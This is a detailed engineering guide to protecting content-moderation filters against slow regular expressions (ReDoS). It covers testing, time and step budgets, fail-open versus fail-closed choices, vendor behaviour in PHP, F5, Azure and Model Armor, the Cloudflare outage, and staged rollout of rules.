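Many maintainers are tired of ReDoS reports. In their review, Bhuiyan and colleagues collected comments in which developers called them a waste of time, or pointed out that users could only attack themselves. In a sample of about a million automatic update requests that mentioned ReDoS, developers accepted about half, a lower rate than for other security updates. The maintainers have a case, since only seven of the 35 research papers in the review considered whether an attacker could reach the pattern through a complete application. In one influential study, a ten-second stall required 100,000 to a million characters, while common web servers limit request headers to about 8 KB. Bhuiyan and colleagues found no public description of a deliberate denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS.

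Other researchers cite the outages at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, and a 2018 study that found 339 of 2,846 popular websites vulnerable. Mahassadi and colleagues checked 286 ReDoS vulnerabilities published between 2019 and 2023 against a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, compiled from a government catalogue and three security organisations. The list included 277 of them, or 97%.

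The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. None of the ReDoS vulnerabilities in the study appears in the government catalogue itself, which Mahassadi and colleagues consider the most reliable source. They were also rated no more likely to be exploited than other vulnerabilities on a standard forecasting score. A vulnerability can be on the list without having caused an outage, and the researchers qualify their results with "if these results bear out". The figure is a reason to distrust claims that nobody attempts these attacks, but it is a poor estimate of how often they succeed.

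A team can settle most individual cases by testing four things: reachability, length, frequency and effect.

The tester sends a harmless marker through the public interface to check whether user input can reach the slow code. ShadowProbe found an exponential-time routine in Python that had gone unnoticed since 2013, but the routine is slow only for unusual arrangements of classes in a program, which a user submitting a post can't normally supply.

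The tester runs the worst known input at every length that earlier stages allow, including short ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues attacked a small web application through a text-shortening function in Django, a Python web framework. Inputs of 5,000 characters cut the server's throughput to about a tenth of normal, while inputs of 10,000 had no effect because the hosting service rejected them. Another library accepted only email addresses of 6 to 60 characters, but 25 characters were enough to stall the server running it.

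If a request takes *t* seconds of processor time and the filter has *w* workers, *w*/*t* such requests per second use all its capacity. With four workers and requests that take 50 milliseconds each, that is 80 requests per second. If each account may send two per second, the attacker needs 40 accounts.

To measure an attack's effect, the tester sends ordinary posts while it runs and measures what happens to them. In tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues, official severity scores were a poor guide to this effect. A flaw rated 7.5 out of 10 hardly changed average response times, while one rated 5.3 reduced throughput to less than a tenth of its normal level. The attack has to send requests at a rate the server could handle if they were ordinary. Otherwise, the test only shows that the server received too many requests.

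Bhuiyan and colleagues propose calling a slow regex a vulnerability only if other users experience dropped requests or extreme delays. That definition is too narrow for a filter that fails open, because a single unchecked post is a successful attack. Testing how a slow post affects a filter must therefore also include content the filter should block, both in the slow post and in the posts queued behind it.

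### Keeping slow inputs as regression tests

Every slow input the team finds should become a permanent test, because a later edit or library update can bring the problem back. A generator is better than a fixed string because it lets the test run at several input sizes. For the account-number pattern `^\d+-?\d+$`, the generator produces *n* digits followed by a letter.

The test then compares the work done with a step budget. Suppose the team allows ten steps per character for the repaired pattern.

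| Digits | Budget | Combinations tried by the old pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 499,500 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,999,000 |

If somebody restores the old pattern, it exceeds the budget by a factor of about 50 at the first size and 100 at the second. The budget can therefore allow for small changes between library versions and still catch a return to quadratic growth. For a pattern that was once exponential, the test should also include inputs of 20 to 40 characters.

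Some engines can enforce the budget. PHP, for example, lets a program cap the number of backtracking steps, so the test can set a cap and fail if the search reaches it. For other code, the team can count processor instructions with a profiler such as Linux's perf, which Petsios and colleagues used for their final measurements. If only clock time is available, the test should run in its own process with a generous time limit, so that a stalled search fails one test instead of freezing the whole suite.

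The suite should run after any change to a pattern, parser, tokenizer or engine, and before anyone raises a size limit.

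## Setting limits and deciding what happens when they are reached

Testing finds only some slow inputs, so a filter also needs limits that hold for untested inputs. If a check stops at its limit before reaching a verdict, the service has to decide what to do with the content.

### What each limit bounds

| Limit on | What it bounds | Where to enforce it | Can it stop a running search? |
|---|---|---|---|
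| Length | Size of a stage's input | Before each stage, and again after any stage that enlarges the text | No, it only prevents the start |
| Steps | Work inside one engine | In the engine's own loop | Yes |
| Time | Processor time or waiting time | In the engine, or from outside the process | Only if the engine checks the clock or something can kill the process |
| Memory | Size of a process | Operating system or container | Usually by killing the whole process |
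| Number of matches | Repeated searches and later work | In the loop that collects matches | Only between matches |

A length limit is the easiest of these to apply. It puts a known maximum on the work a quadratic check can do, but it does little against an exponential check, which can stall on a few dozen characters. A step limit works for both, and it stops a check at the same point on every machine, however busy. Only the engine can count its own steps, so a team can set a step limit only if its engine supports one.

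Time limits are hard to enforce. A program can stop waiting for a search without stopping the search itself, as Wikimedia found when the timeouts in ORES left the slow regex running. The search stops at the limit only if the engine checks the time itself, as .NET's does, or if the search runs in a separate process that the operating system can kill. Killing a process also ends any other checks it is running, so each process should handle one request at a time. The same applies to memory limits.

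A limit on the number of matches mainly helps redactors, which search again after every match. On 50,000 b's, the pattern `.*a|b` makes a typical engine read about 1.25 billion letters to find every match. If the redactor stops after 100 matches, the engine reads about 100 × 50,000 = 5 million letters. The limit has no effect on a single slow search that finds nothing.

### A shared budget for the whole request

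Suppose a filter has 500 rules and stops each one after 100 milliseconds. One post can still occupy a worker for 500 × 0.1 = 50 seconds. To prevent this, the filter can give each request a time budget that all the rules share. Each rule can then run for its own maximum or the time left in the budget, whichever is shorter. The total can exceed the budget by at most the duration of the longest operation that the filter can't interrupt.

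The filter's spare capacity determines how large the budget can be. If four workers receive 1,000 ordinary posts a second and each post takes one millisecond to check, the posts use the capacity of one worker and leave that of three. An attacker whose requests each use the full budget of *B* seconds needs to send 3/*B* requests per second to use up the rest.

| Budget per request | Slow requests needed to use all spare capacity |
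|---|---|
| 50 s | 3.6 per minute |
| 1 s | 3 per second |
| 0.1 s | 30 per second |
| 0.02 s | 150 per second |

A smaller time budget cuts off more genuine posts. If one genuine post in 10,000 takes more than 20 milliseconds to check, a 20-millisecond budget leaves 8,640 of them without a verdict each day at a traffic of 86.4 million posts a day. The team should first measure how long its slowest genuine posts take, then set the budget somewhat above that.

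Each rule still needs its own time limit, or the first slow rule can use up the whole budget before the others run. Suppose a filter has 500 rules, a total budget of 100 milliseconds and a limit of 10 milliseconds per rule, and an ordinary rule takes 0.02 milliseconds. Even if nine rules reach their limit, the other 491 finish, because 9 × 10 + 491 × 0.02 is about 99.8 milliseconds. If the first ten rules reach their limit, the remaining 490 never run. Rules against the worst harms should therefore run first.

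The budget should count processor time or steps, with a separate deadline for how long the user waits. Clock time includes time spent waiting for a free processor, so a harmless post could exceed a clock-time budget just because the server is busy. A team can convert between processor time and steps by measuring how fast its engine runs. At 100 million steps per second, 10 milliseconds is a million steps. The budget also has to cover retries, because a caller that tries twice more after a timeout triples the computation for that post.

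### How a length limit created a gap in fastapi-guard

fastapi-guard is a security library for FastAPI, a Python web framework. It uses regexes to search incoming requests for attack strings, and this search is on by default. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025), some of the patterns backtracked so much that one request of a few kilobytes could make a service unresponsive for hours. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1359* (2026) gives timings for a crafted request at three sizes.

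| Size of request body | Time |
|---|---|
| About 400 bytes | 3.8 s |
| About 800 bytes | 78 s |
| About 1,600 bytes | Over 15 minutes |

According to OSV, the time grows as the fifth power of the input size, so each doubling should eventually multiply it by 32. The first doubling multiplied it by about 21. Limiting the size of the whole request would not have been a practical fix, since many genuine requests are longer than 800 bytes.

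Version 3.0.1 instead limited how much text each repetition in a pattern could match. In a simplified example, the pattern `begin.*end` finds "begin" followed by "end" anywhere later on the same line. On a 10,000-character line that repeats "begin" and never contains "end", a backtracking engine searches to the end of the line from each of the 2,000 "begin"s, which takes about 10 million checks. With `begin.{0,100}end`, it tries at most 101 gaps after each "begin", or about 200,000 in total.

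The new rule is about 50 times faster, but it no longer finds "begin" and "end" with 101 characters between them. An attacker can make the gap longer to avoid a match. In fastapi-guard, the repaired rule for script tags missed any tag with more than 100 characters of attributes, and OSV's *CVE-2025-54365* (2025) reports that most of the patterns in version 3.0.1 could be bypassed. That record appeared on 23 July 2025, 16 days after the first one, and version 3.0.2 fixed the problem.

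The limit was hard to notice because it was inside the pattern. The search finished normally and returned "no match", as it would for harmless text. When a service rejects an overlong request, by contrast, the rejection makes clear that the request was not checked.

A sound repair must find everything the old rule found or report that it may have missed something. For the toy rule, ordinary code can find the first "begin" and the last "end" on each line and check which comes first. This takes two linear searches and needs no limit on the gap. If a limit must stay, the filter can return "not checked" when the text after an opening marker is too long. That would happen rarely with genuine tags but constantly with a rule for a common word.

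Tests for such a repair should include gaps just below, at and just above the new limit, and one far longer. For the toy rule, these could be gaps of 99, 100, 101 and 10,000 characters, the last two of which would have exposed the fault.

#### Timeouts in the later engine

According to Wiz, a security company, version 3.0.2 also added a timeout. Two documents describe the project's current approach: guard_core's *Detection Engine*, which includes source code, and *Detection Tuning*, a guide by the library's developer, rennf93. By default, each pattern can run for up to two seconds, and the text can be up to 10,000 characters long. The guide warns that a short timeout may cause the library to miss attacks in complex inputs.

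In the published code, a search that times out returns `None`, the same value as a search that finds nothing, so the check fails open and the caller can't tell that it timed out. The timeout may not save any time either. The code runs the search in a thread and tries to cancel it after the time limit, but Python can't cancel a call that has already started. The code then waits for the thread to finish before returning. In the usual build of Python, a regex search also prevents other threads in the same process from running Python code. A team that uses this engine should test the timeout with a deliberately slow toy pattern and, if it doesn't work, run searches in a process the team can kill.

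The length limit has two gaps. The engine applies it after normalizing and decoding the text, so those steps process text of any length that the server accepts. When the engine shortens a text, it tries to keep the parts surrounding any of 21 signs of an attack, such as an opening script tag, but it passes the result to the rules as a plain string, with nothing to indicate that text was removed.

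### Checking long text in overlapping windows

A filter can check a long text in pieces instead of cutting off the end. If the pieces don't overlap, a banned phrase that crosses a boundary goes unseen. Overlapping windows reduce this risk. With windows of length *L* and an overlap of *v*, each window starts *L* − *v* characters after the previous one. For a text of *n* characters that is longer than one window, the number of windows is

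*N* = (*n* − *v*) / (*L* − *v*), rounded up.

The longest item that is sure to appear whole in some window has *v* + 1 characters. The worst place for an item to start is character *L* − *v* of a window, just before the next window begins. From there to the end of the window, counting the item's first character, there are *L* − (*L* − *v* − 1) = *v* + 1 characters. A longer item starting there doesn't fit, and the next window begins too late to include its first character.

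The table uses a text of 100,000 characters and windows of 2,000. The last column is *n* + (*N* − 1)*v*, since every window after the first repeats *v* characters.

| Overlap | Windows | Longest item sure to appear whole | Characters processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 56 | 201 | 111,000 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,001 | 198,000 |
| 1,900 | 981 | 1,901 | 1,962,000 |

A small overlap between windows adds little processing, but the amount rises steeply as the overlap approaches the length of the window. The overlap has to cover the item and any neighbouring characters that a rule checks. For example, to find exactly 16 digits, the filter must also check one character on each side, so all 18 characters must fit in one window and the overlap must be at least 17. The filter should also ignore a match that touches the edge of a window, unless that is also the edge of the text,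 because another digit may be just outside.

Windows also limit the number of steps in a quadratic check. With an overlap of 200, checking the 56 windows takes about 56 × 2,000²/2 = 112 million steps, compared with 5 billion for the whole text at once. The number of windows still needs to count towards the request's budget.

Even overlapping windows can separate passages that depend on each other for their meaning. A post might introduce a list of insults as examples for a training course, then give the insults 5,000 characters later. A guard model that reads only the window containing the insults may wrongly flag it. The model can also miss a harmful request if it is split into two parts that each look harmless. One remedy is to give the guard model a short summary of the earlier text with each window, though the summary can leave out the detail that matters. A rule that counts things, such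 as links per post, should add up its results across windows without counting the overlaps twice.

Checking more windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a guard model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5.4% of harmless texts with 56 windows (1 − 0.999<sup>56</sup>). A team should therefore set its threshold using whole posts of realistic length.

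Word lists and many regexes don't need overlapping windows. Aho–Corasick can save its position in the tree at the end of one piece and continue from there in the next. Some automaton-based engines can do the same with their list of possible positions, and Hyperscan has a streaming mode for this.

### What existing products do at the limit

#### PHP

PHP's function `preg_match` returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match and `false` for an error, such as reaching the engine's limit. A common test, `if (preg_match(...))`, treats an error as no match. bugzilla77 (2015) reported in *Bug #70110 preg_match problem* that a test version of PHP 7 returned `false` for a simple pattern that should have matched 16,384 characters. That version compiled patterns to faster machine code, which had a fixed amount of memory for keeping its place. The developers kept the return value and let programmers get the reason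 from a second function, `preg_last_error()`. Programmers complained for years that their patterns failed silently, and the project closed the report in 2020 as fixed since version 7.3. Other limits, including the one on backtracking, still produce `false`.

The effect depends on what the pattern is for. On the developers' mailing list, Dan Ackroyd warned that attackers could find inputs that made security checks give wrong answers, and asked for an exception, which stops the program unless the code handles it. Christoph Becker replied that programs more often use patterns to accept input that looks right, so a failed check safely rejects the input. Each was right about his own case, because returning `false` makes a list of banned patterns fail open and a list of permitted ones fail closed.

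A filter should test the result with `=== false`. Redactors need a similar test because PHP's `preg_replace` returns `null` on an error. Code that then falls back to the original text publishes it unredacted.

#### F5

F5's BIG-IP ASM, a firewall that checks requests to web applications, took the opposite approach. *The BIG-IP ASM attack signature engine has a limited maximum recursion depth* (Arthur_7109, 2011) quotes F5's explanation that the engine treated a request as a match if it reached its limit before it could rule out a match. F5 accepted possible false alarms so that no unverified request would get through.

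Customers switched off the checks because of the false alarms. Arthur_7109 had disabled more than 100 attack signatures for one application, although the busiest processor was only 14% occupied. The default limit was 5,000, and Arthur_7109 noted that PHP's apparently equivalent setting was 100,000. In another discussion, *ASM Attack Signatures*, a customer's web forms reached the limit because they sent back a long record of their earlier state. F5's support team suggested either changing the limit for the whole device or removing the signature check from the field containing that record. An F5 employee later recommended version 11.2, which reduced the problem.

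If ordinary traffic reaches the limit, a strict policy can therefore leave a service with fewer checks than a more lenient one. One policy also may not cover every limit in a product. F5's *Bug ID 1494833* (2024) describes a later fault in which a signature failed to match when it exceeded 65,535 states, which let the attack through. F5 rated the fault critical and has since fixed it.

#### Azure

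Microsoft's documentation from November 2025 and its text as of April 2026 both state that the Azure filter fails open. But the field that contains the error message is called `content_filter_result` in the first and `content_filter_results` in the second. Code that checks only one name could miss the error and treat an unfiltered answer as clean. A safer program checks both names and treats a response with no filter results as unchecked. Microsoft's newer overview of its guardrails explains what happens when a filter detects a risk, but not what happens when it fails to finish, so customers would need to test this or ask Microsoft.

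#### Google Model Armor

Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and model responses, now reports when a text is too long. Most of its filters accept up to 65,536 tokens. According to Google Cloud, a filter that finds nothing in a longer text returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. As of June 2025, according to the documentation, accuracy still fell above the limit and the service returned no error.

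A filter can return `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` even when it has found a match. Customers can write exclusion rules to exempt certain text from a filter, but Model Armor applies them only to the first 0.5 MB. If a longer text contains a match that these rules don't cover in that part, the filter also returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`. A caller that treats this value as harmless could then publish the text despite the match. Model Armor handles links differently and scans only the first 256 web addresses.

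The result also depends on which program calls the service, so a customer has to check the whole request path as well as the filter. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google's platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, so unscreened prompts or responses can get through. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, blocks the request when Model Armor returns an error unless the operator changes a setting.

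| Product | At the limit or on an error | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| PHP `preg_match` | Search stops | `false`, easily read as "no match" |
| F5 BIG-IP ASM, 2011 | Counts as a match | An alarm |
| Azure content filter | Request completes unfiltered | Success code, with an error inside the response |
| Model Armor, called directly | Filter skips an overlong text | A separate "skipped" value |
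| Model Armor in Google's agent platform | Request continues unscreened | An ordinary response |

### Failing open or failing closed

The main argument for failing open is that nearly all posts are harmless, so blocking everything when a filter breaks down silences many people to stop a few bad posts. The service can often check the posts later and delete those it should have blocked. Failing closed also lets an attacker silence others. If a filter checks a whole discussion thread at once, one comment that is slow to check could block every reply.

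One argument for failing closed is that an attacker can choose which posts the filter fails to check. Another is that some harm cannot be undone, such as the publication of somebody's medical records.

The better choice depends on how likely an unfinished post is to be harmful. Call this probability *p*. Let *H* be the cost of publishing a harmful post and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing open costs *pH* per post on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

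*p* = *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If publishing a harmful post is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, failing open and failing closed do equal harm when *p* is about 0.1%. Suppose that one ordinary post in 10,000 is harmful. During a breakdown that affects all posts equally, *p* is 0.01%, and failing open does about a tenth as much harm as failing closed. But if 5% of the posts that use up their own budget are harmful, failing open does about 50 times as much harm as failing closed.

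A filter should therefore treat these two groups differently. A post that reaches its own limit is unusual, and its author may have made it slow to check on purpose, so the service should not publish it without a further check. Posts that went unchecked because the workers were busy are mostly ordinary, so the decision to publish them can depend more on the possible harm, though an attacker may cause the overload to slip a harmful post through.

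### Courses between the two

A service can hold the post and repeat the check with a larger budget on separate machines. Repeating it with the same budget usually won't help, because the same slow input will reach the limit again. Bifrost holds a model's complete answer until Model Armor has checked it, so the user waits longer but sees nothing unchecked. Quarantine is a stricter form of holding, in which the service stores the content where other users and programs can't open it. This suits files, which could otherwise reach other systems before the check ends.

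A simpler check gives a faster answer. Its running time must be predictable, as with a linear word search or a single-pass classifier, or it may stall on the same post. Its threshold can be stricter than usual, as with the fallback for a guard model.

Human review is the most flexible choice but the easiest to overload. The attacker who could occupy four workers with 24 requests a minute would send 34,560 posts a day. If each reviewer spends a minute per post and works eight hours a day, the service needs 72 reviewers to handle them. A service should limit how many posts each account can add to the review queue, and decide in advance what happens when the queue is full.

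The service can also allow the content but restrict what it does. It might publish a post without its links or show it only to the author's followers. An AI agent could keep answering questions but lose access to payments and email until the check finishes.

| Possible harm | The content can wait | The content is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo, such as spam | Hold for a larger check; if that fails, publish without links | Simpler check, publish, then check again |
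| Serious but partly reversible, such as harassment | Hold, then human review | Simpler check with a stricter threshold, limited audience, then prompt review |
| Severe or irreversible, such as leaked medical records or an agent's payment | Quarantine until a full check or review finishes | Block, and offer another route, such as a staffed phone line |

Urgency depends on the sender's situation as well as the type of service. A message to a crisis line can't wait in a review queue, so the last cell needs a route to people who will answer. Every held post also needs a time limit, after which the service makes a final decision and tells the author.

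### Keeping "not checked" separate from "clean"

The service can make these choices only if the filter does not report unfinished checks as "clean". Each check should return one of at least three results: "match", "clean" or "not checked". A "not checked" result should include the reason. When the service combines several checks, one match makes the combined result "match", even if other checks did not finish. If nothing matches, the combined result is "clean" only if every required check finished, and "not checked" otherwise.

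Google Cloud's Model Armor has a field that reports whether its filters ran, regardless of whether anything matched. According to *Enum InvocationResult (0.4.0)*, `PARTIAL` means some filters were skipped or failed, and `FAILURE` means all of them were skipped or failed. But a caller may never see the field. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an ordinary response through Google's platform doesn't prove that screening took place, and recommends tracking skipped and failed checks separately in the logs.

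The program should set the result to "not checked" before the check starts and change it only when the check finishes. A crash or an unhandled error then leaves the result as "not checked". If a rule that exempts content, such as a list of trusted links, does not finish, the program must not treat the content as exempt. A redactor should withhold a text if any of its rules did not finish on that text, even if other rules have already blacked out some names.

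To test this, the team can lower each limit in turn until a harmless post reaches it, then follow the post through to the page users see. The team should repeat the test with a post the filter ought to block, since the two posts can take different routes through the code.

The stored result should also list which checks did not finish. If three of 500 rules ran out of time, the second check has to run only those three, so it may be practical to give each a time limit that would be far too long if applied to all 500.

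## Releasing rules and containing a slow filter

Graham-Cumming describes how Cloudflare engineers mistakenly removed a safeguard against regexes that used too much processor time while rewriting the company's web firewall to use less of it. A few weeks later, on 2 July 2019, a new rule with a slow regex exhausted every processor core that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's network.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
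|---|---|
| 13:31 | An engineer merges the approved rule change |
| 13:37 | The automated tests run and pass |
| 13:42 | The rule goes to the whole network |
| 13:45 | The first alert arrives |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the firewall as the cause and rule out an attack |
| 14:02 | Staff propose turning the firewall off worldwide |
| 14:07 | A team member turns it off |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor load return to normal |
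| 14:52 | The firewall is back on worldwide |

Visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages for 27 minutes, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. The sites then ran without the firewall for 43 minutes, though Cloudflare's other protections stayed on.

### Why nothing stopped the rule

Cloudflare meant to run the rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall applies a rule to real traffic and records matches without blocking anything. The firewall still has to run the regex to find matches, so simulating a rule takes as much processor time as enforcing it. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* points out that simulated rules ran on the same machines as enforced ones. Cloudflare could have tested the rule on separate machines with a copy of the traffic, without slowing anyone down.

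The automated tests sent the firewall a huge collection of requests and checked whether it blocked and allowed the right ones, but they did not check processor use. An alarm on the suite's total running time would not have helped either, because according to the build logs, the new rule did not increase it.

Cloudflare released new software in stages over hours or days, first to a location that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three more test locations, and finally to the world. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new threats. The system that distributed them usually reached every machine within 2.29 seconds. This rule was a minor, non-urgent change, but the procedure still allowed it to skip the stages.

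The off switch was hard to reach because Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own products, and the sign-in service was down too. Some employees had also lost their access because they rarely used the control panel, and few had practised the emergency route around it. Undoing the rule normally would have required running the complete firewall build twice.

### What Cloudflare repaired

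Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes and seven repairs.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The regex could backtrack enormously | Inspect all 3,868 managed rules by hand |
| Engineers had removed the processor safeguard | Put it back |
| The regex engine had no guaranteed running time | Switch to RE2 or Rust's engine |
| The tests did not measure processor use | Profile every rule in the test suite |
| Routine rules could go worldwide at once | Staged rollout, with an exception for active attacks |
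| Customers could not reach their dashboard | An emergency way to move it off the affected network |
| Staff updated the public status page too slowly | Automatic updates |

The inspection covered only existing rules, and the firewall team was making about eight changes a day (476 in 60 days). The new engine also protects against slow rules written later. According to Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020), the switch was complete that July. Average processor use did not measurably change, but execution times at the 95th and 99th percentiles fell. The first version of the new engine's pattern cache used "a staggering amount of memory", so a team should release a new engine as carefully as a new rule.

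The published list included no fix for the other four causes: the slow rollback, the late first alert, the unpractised emergency route and the expired credentials. Access problems slowed the response again in two outages in late 2025, according to Cloudflare's December 2025 plan, *Code Orange: Fail Small*. Both outages began with a configuration change that went worldwide in seconds because staged rollout still didn't cover configuration.

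In November 2025, a data file for Cloudflare's bot detector doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 entries. The software that read it crashed instead of keeping the previous file (Cloudflare, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). *Code Orange* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the company released most configuration changes in stages, and its software fell back on the last working version if it couldn't read a new one. Cloudflare had also built backup sign-in routes for 18 key services and held an emergency drill with more than 200 people.

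### A release procedure for rules

#### Profile the cost of each rule

A performance profile records how much processor time a rule takes on a sample of recent posts and on worst-case inputs of the largest permitted size. It shows how much processor capacity the rule will need at full scale. *Osprey* (Miller and Ayu) reports that Discord's rule engine handled about 400 million user actions a day in December 2025, or 4,630 a second on average. A new rule that ran on every action and took one millisecond would keep almost five processor cores busy.

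For many rules, Cloudflare's firewall first checks whether the request contains a byte or string required for a match, and skips the rule if it doesn't. An attacker can add that byte or string, so the profile should include posts that contain it.

#### Release in stages

In a staged rollout, the rule first runs on a small share of posts. The number of posts it has checked matters more than how long it has been running. Suppose a service gets 500 posts a second and the rule stalls on one post in 10,000. In ten minutes at 1% of traffic, the rule checks 3,000 posts, and the chance that at least one of them stalls it is 1 − 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>, or 26%. For a 95% chance, it needs to check about 30,000 posts, which takes 100 minutes at 1% of traffic or ten minutes at 10%.

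A staged rollout can't reveal a fault that nothing triggers during it. Google released faulty code region by region before its outage of 12 June 2025, but according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part never ran during the rollout. It was triggered later by a policy change that contained blank fields and was copied worldwide within seconds. An attacker's input may also first appear long after the last stage, so staged rollout doesn't replace worst-case tests.

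#### Roll back automatically

Cloudflare automatically stops and reverses a software release when a service's health gets worse. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a service that must keep errors below 0.1% of requests, averaged over ten minutes. If 1% of requests start to fail, the average passes that threshold after one minute. The team also replays data from past incidents to see how quickly the system would have reacted.

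A slow rule can cause long delays before it causes any errors, so a filter also needs thresholds for processor time and unfinished checks. Each machine should keep the previous rule set so that a rollback doesn't have to wait for a build. A rollback may leave searches started by the slow rule running. *Fighting spam with Haskell* describes a Facebook anti-spam system in which requests already in progress finish on the old rules after a rule change. If an old search would take hours, the operator has to kill it.

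#### Rehearse the off switch for one rule

In 2019 Cloudflare's staff turned off the entire firewall to stop one rule. A switch for single rules avoids this, but it needs testing on every type of rule. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the company had such a switch and had used it successfully several times. On December 5, staff used it for the first time on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code expected a result from the rule and failed. Sites accounting for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare served returned errors for some 25 minutes.

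Staff were turning off an internal testing tool and thought this would not affect customers. They had released a related change, a larger memory buffer for requests, in stages. A team should therefore try even an apparently harmless off switch on one machine first and check that machine for a few seconds. The switch must also work when the filter and the usual sign-in service are down, and anything the disabled rule would have checked should count as "not checked".

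### When new abuse can't wait

Moderation teams need to change rules often. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that the social network Bluesky produces 22 rules a month with Discord's engine, up from 13 with its earlier tools. If a spam campaign sends 100 messages a minute, a half-hour rollout could let up to 3,000 more through.

Most changes are less urgent. Cloudflare's plan describes near-instant changes as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In the normal release cycle described in Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, new firewall rules only log their matches for a week before they take their intended action. Cloudflare releases rules for new vulnerabilities faster. On 15 May 2026, for example, it released two emergency rules against attacks on the web server nginx (Cloudflare, 2026). According to Surfing Complexity, some risk from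 emergency releases is unavoidable.

A team can make the fast route safer with little delay by running the new rule on 30,000 stored posts, which takes 0.6 seconds at 0.02 milliseconds each, and then on the rule's worst-case inputs. An enforced time limit also bounds the damage. If 500 posts arrive each second and every one reaches a 10-millisecond limit for the new rule, the rule occupies five workers, so a filter with five spare workers would keep running. The team should use the fast route only for rules against abuse already under way, and should still release them in stages of a few minutes each.

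### Keeping slow checks away from other posts

Suppose a filter has 20 workers and receives 500 ordinary posts a second. Each post takes 20 milliseconds to check, so ten workers are kept busy. Then 20 long posts arrive together, and each takes ten seconds to check. The table compares one shared pool with a filter that reserves four workers for long posts.

| | One pool of 20 | Pools of 16 and 4 |
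|---|---|---|
| Workers left for ordinary posts | 0 | 16 |
| Ordinary posts waiting after 10 s | 5,000 | None |
| Time until the long posts are finished | 10 s | 50 s |
| Steady rate of long posts that uses up all capacity for ordinary posts | 1 per second | None, if all go to the pool of 4 |

With one pool, the delay lasts longer than the slow checks. The 20 workers can check 1,000 posts a second, but 500 new ones arrive every second, so the backlog takes another ten seconds to clear. With two pools, the long posts take five times as long, but ordinary posts don't have to wait. The queue for the pool of four needs a maximum length because that pool can finish only 0.4 long posts a second.

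Sorting posts by length misses short posts that make a regex take exponential time. To contain these, the filter can stop any check in the ordinary pool after 0.1 seconds and move the post to the slow pool. Ordinary posts leave six of the 16 workers free, so an attacker would need 6 / 0.1 = 60 slow posts a second to use up the ordinary pool. If the filter has to kill a process to stop the check and a new one takes 0.4 seconds to start, each slow post ties up a worker for half a second, and 12 a second are enough. Keeping a few spare processes already running would shorten the wait for a replacement.

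Facebook's anti-spam system could stop one request without killing the process. It limited how much memory each request could allocate, and any request that exceeded the limit ended with an error. This relied on the programming language Haskell, which can safely abort a calculation partway through. Such a limit would not stop a loop that allocates no memory.

#### Limits per account

Limiting how many checks each account can run at once is more useful here than limiting requests per second. At two requests a second and ten seconds per request, one account can occupy all 20 workers. With a limit of two concurrent checks per account, the attacker needs ten accounts to do this. Two accounts would still fill the slow pool, so the limit there should be one. The filter should count a check as running until the worker has stopped, even if the caller has stopped waiting.

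#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code that stops sending work to a component after repeated failures, then, after a pause, sends it a few requests to see whether it has recovered. In a filter, each rule or stage can have its own breaker. If one rule keeps timing out, its breaker skips it and the other rules continue.

An attacker could trip a breaker to switch off a rule for everyone, so the breaker should require failures from many accounts before tripping. If 50 timeouts all come from one account, the service should restrict that account and keep the rule.

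Brahmbhatt and colleagues use a more gradual method to protect the database that stores their monitoring data. Each success raises the limit on concurrent requests by one, and failures lower it in proportion to the failure rate. The limit never falls below a fixed minimum, so false signals can't stop the traffic completely.

### How retries multiply the load

If an app, a gateway and a moderation service each try a failing request three times, one post can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 checks. At ten seconds each, the checks take 270 seconds of worker time, enough to occupy all 20 workers for 13.5 seconds.

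Retries can also keep an overload going after its cause has gone. In the example with one pool, if callers retry each post that times out in the queue twice, demand rises from 500 to 1,500 checks a second, above the filter's capacity of 1,000. If the workers also process the copies that callers have given up on, the queue may never clear. Cloudflare had a milder form of this problem in November 2025, when a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its dashboard after the main repair. Cyber Security News reports that most regions recovered from Google's June 2025 outage within two hours, but one took longer because restarting programs all contacted the same database at once.

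Only one layer should retry, and it should wait a random time that grows, on average, with each attempt. Capping retries at 10% of normal traffic would hold demand in the example to 550 checks a second.

### What to monitor

The filter should record the maximum and total processor time for each rule, because percentiles can miss rare slow cases. Suppose a rule normally takes 0.02 milliseconds, but one post in 10,000 takes ten seconds. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish, stays at 0.02 milliseconds. But at 500 posts a second, a slow post arrives every 20 seconds, and the rule takes up half of one worker's time.

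Comparing processing time with input length shows whether a post is slow for its size. The operator also needs the number of timeouts per account, the share of content that passed unchecked, and the reason it wasn't checked. On Azure, for example, Microsoft advises developers to look for an error object in responses, and counting the responses that contain one shows how often the filter did not run.

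| Measure | Attack | Bad rule | Traffic surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per second | Near normal | Near normal | High |
| Slowest processor time per rule | High for one or a few rules | High for a recently changed rule | Near normal |
| Processor time for a given length | High for a few posts | High for many users' posts | Near normal |
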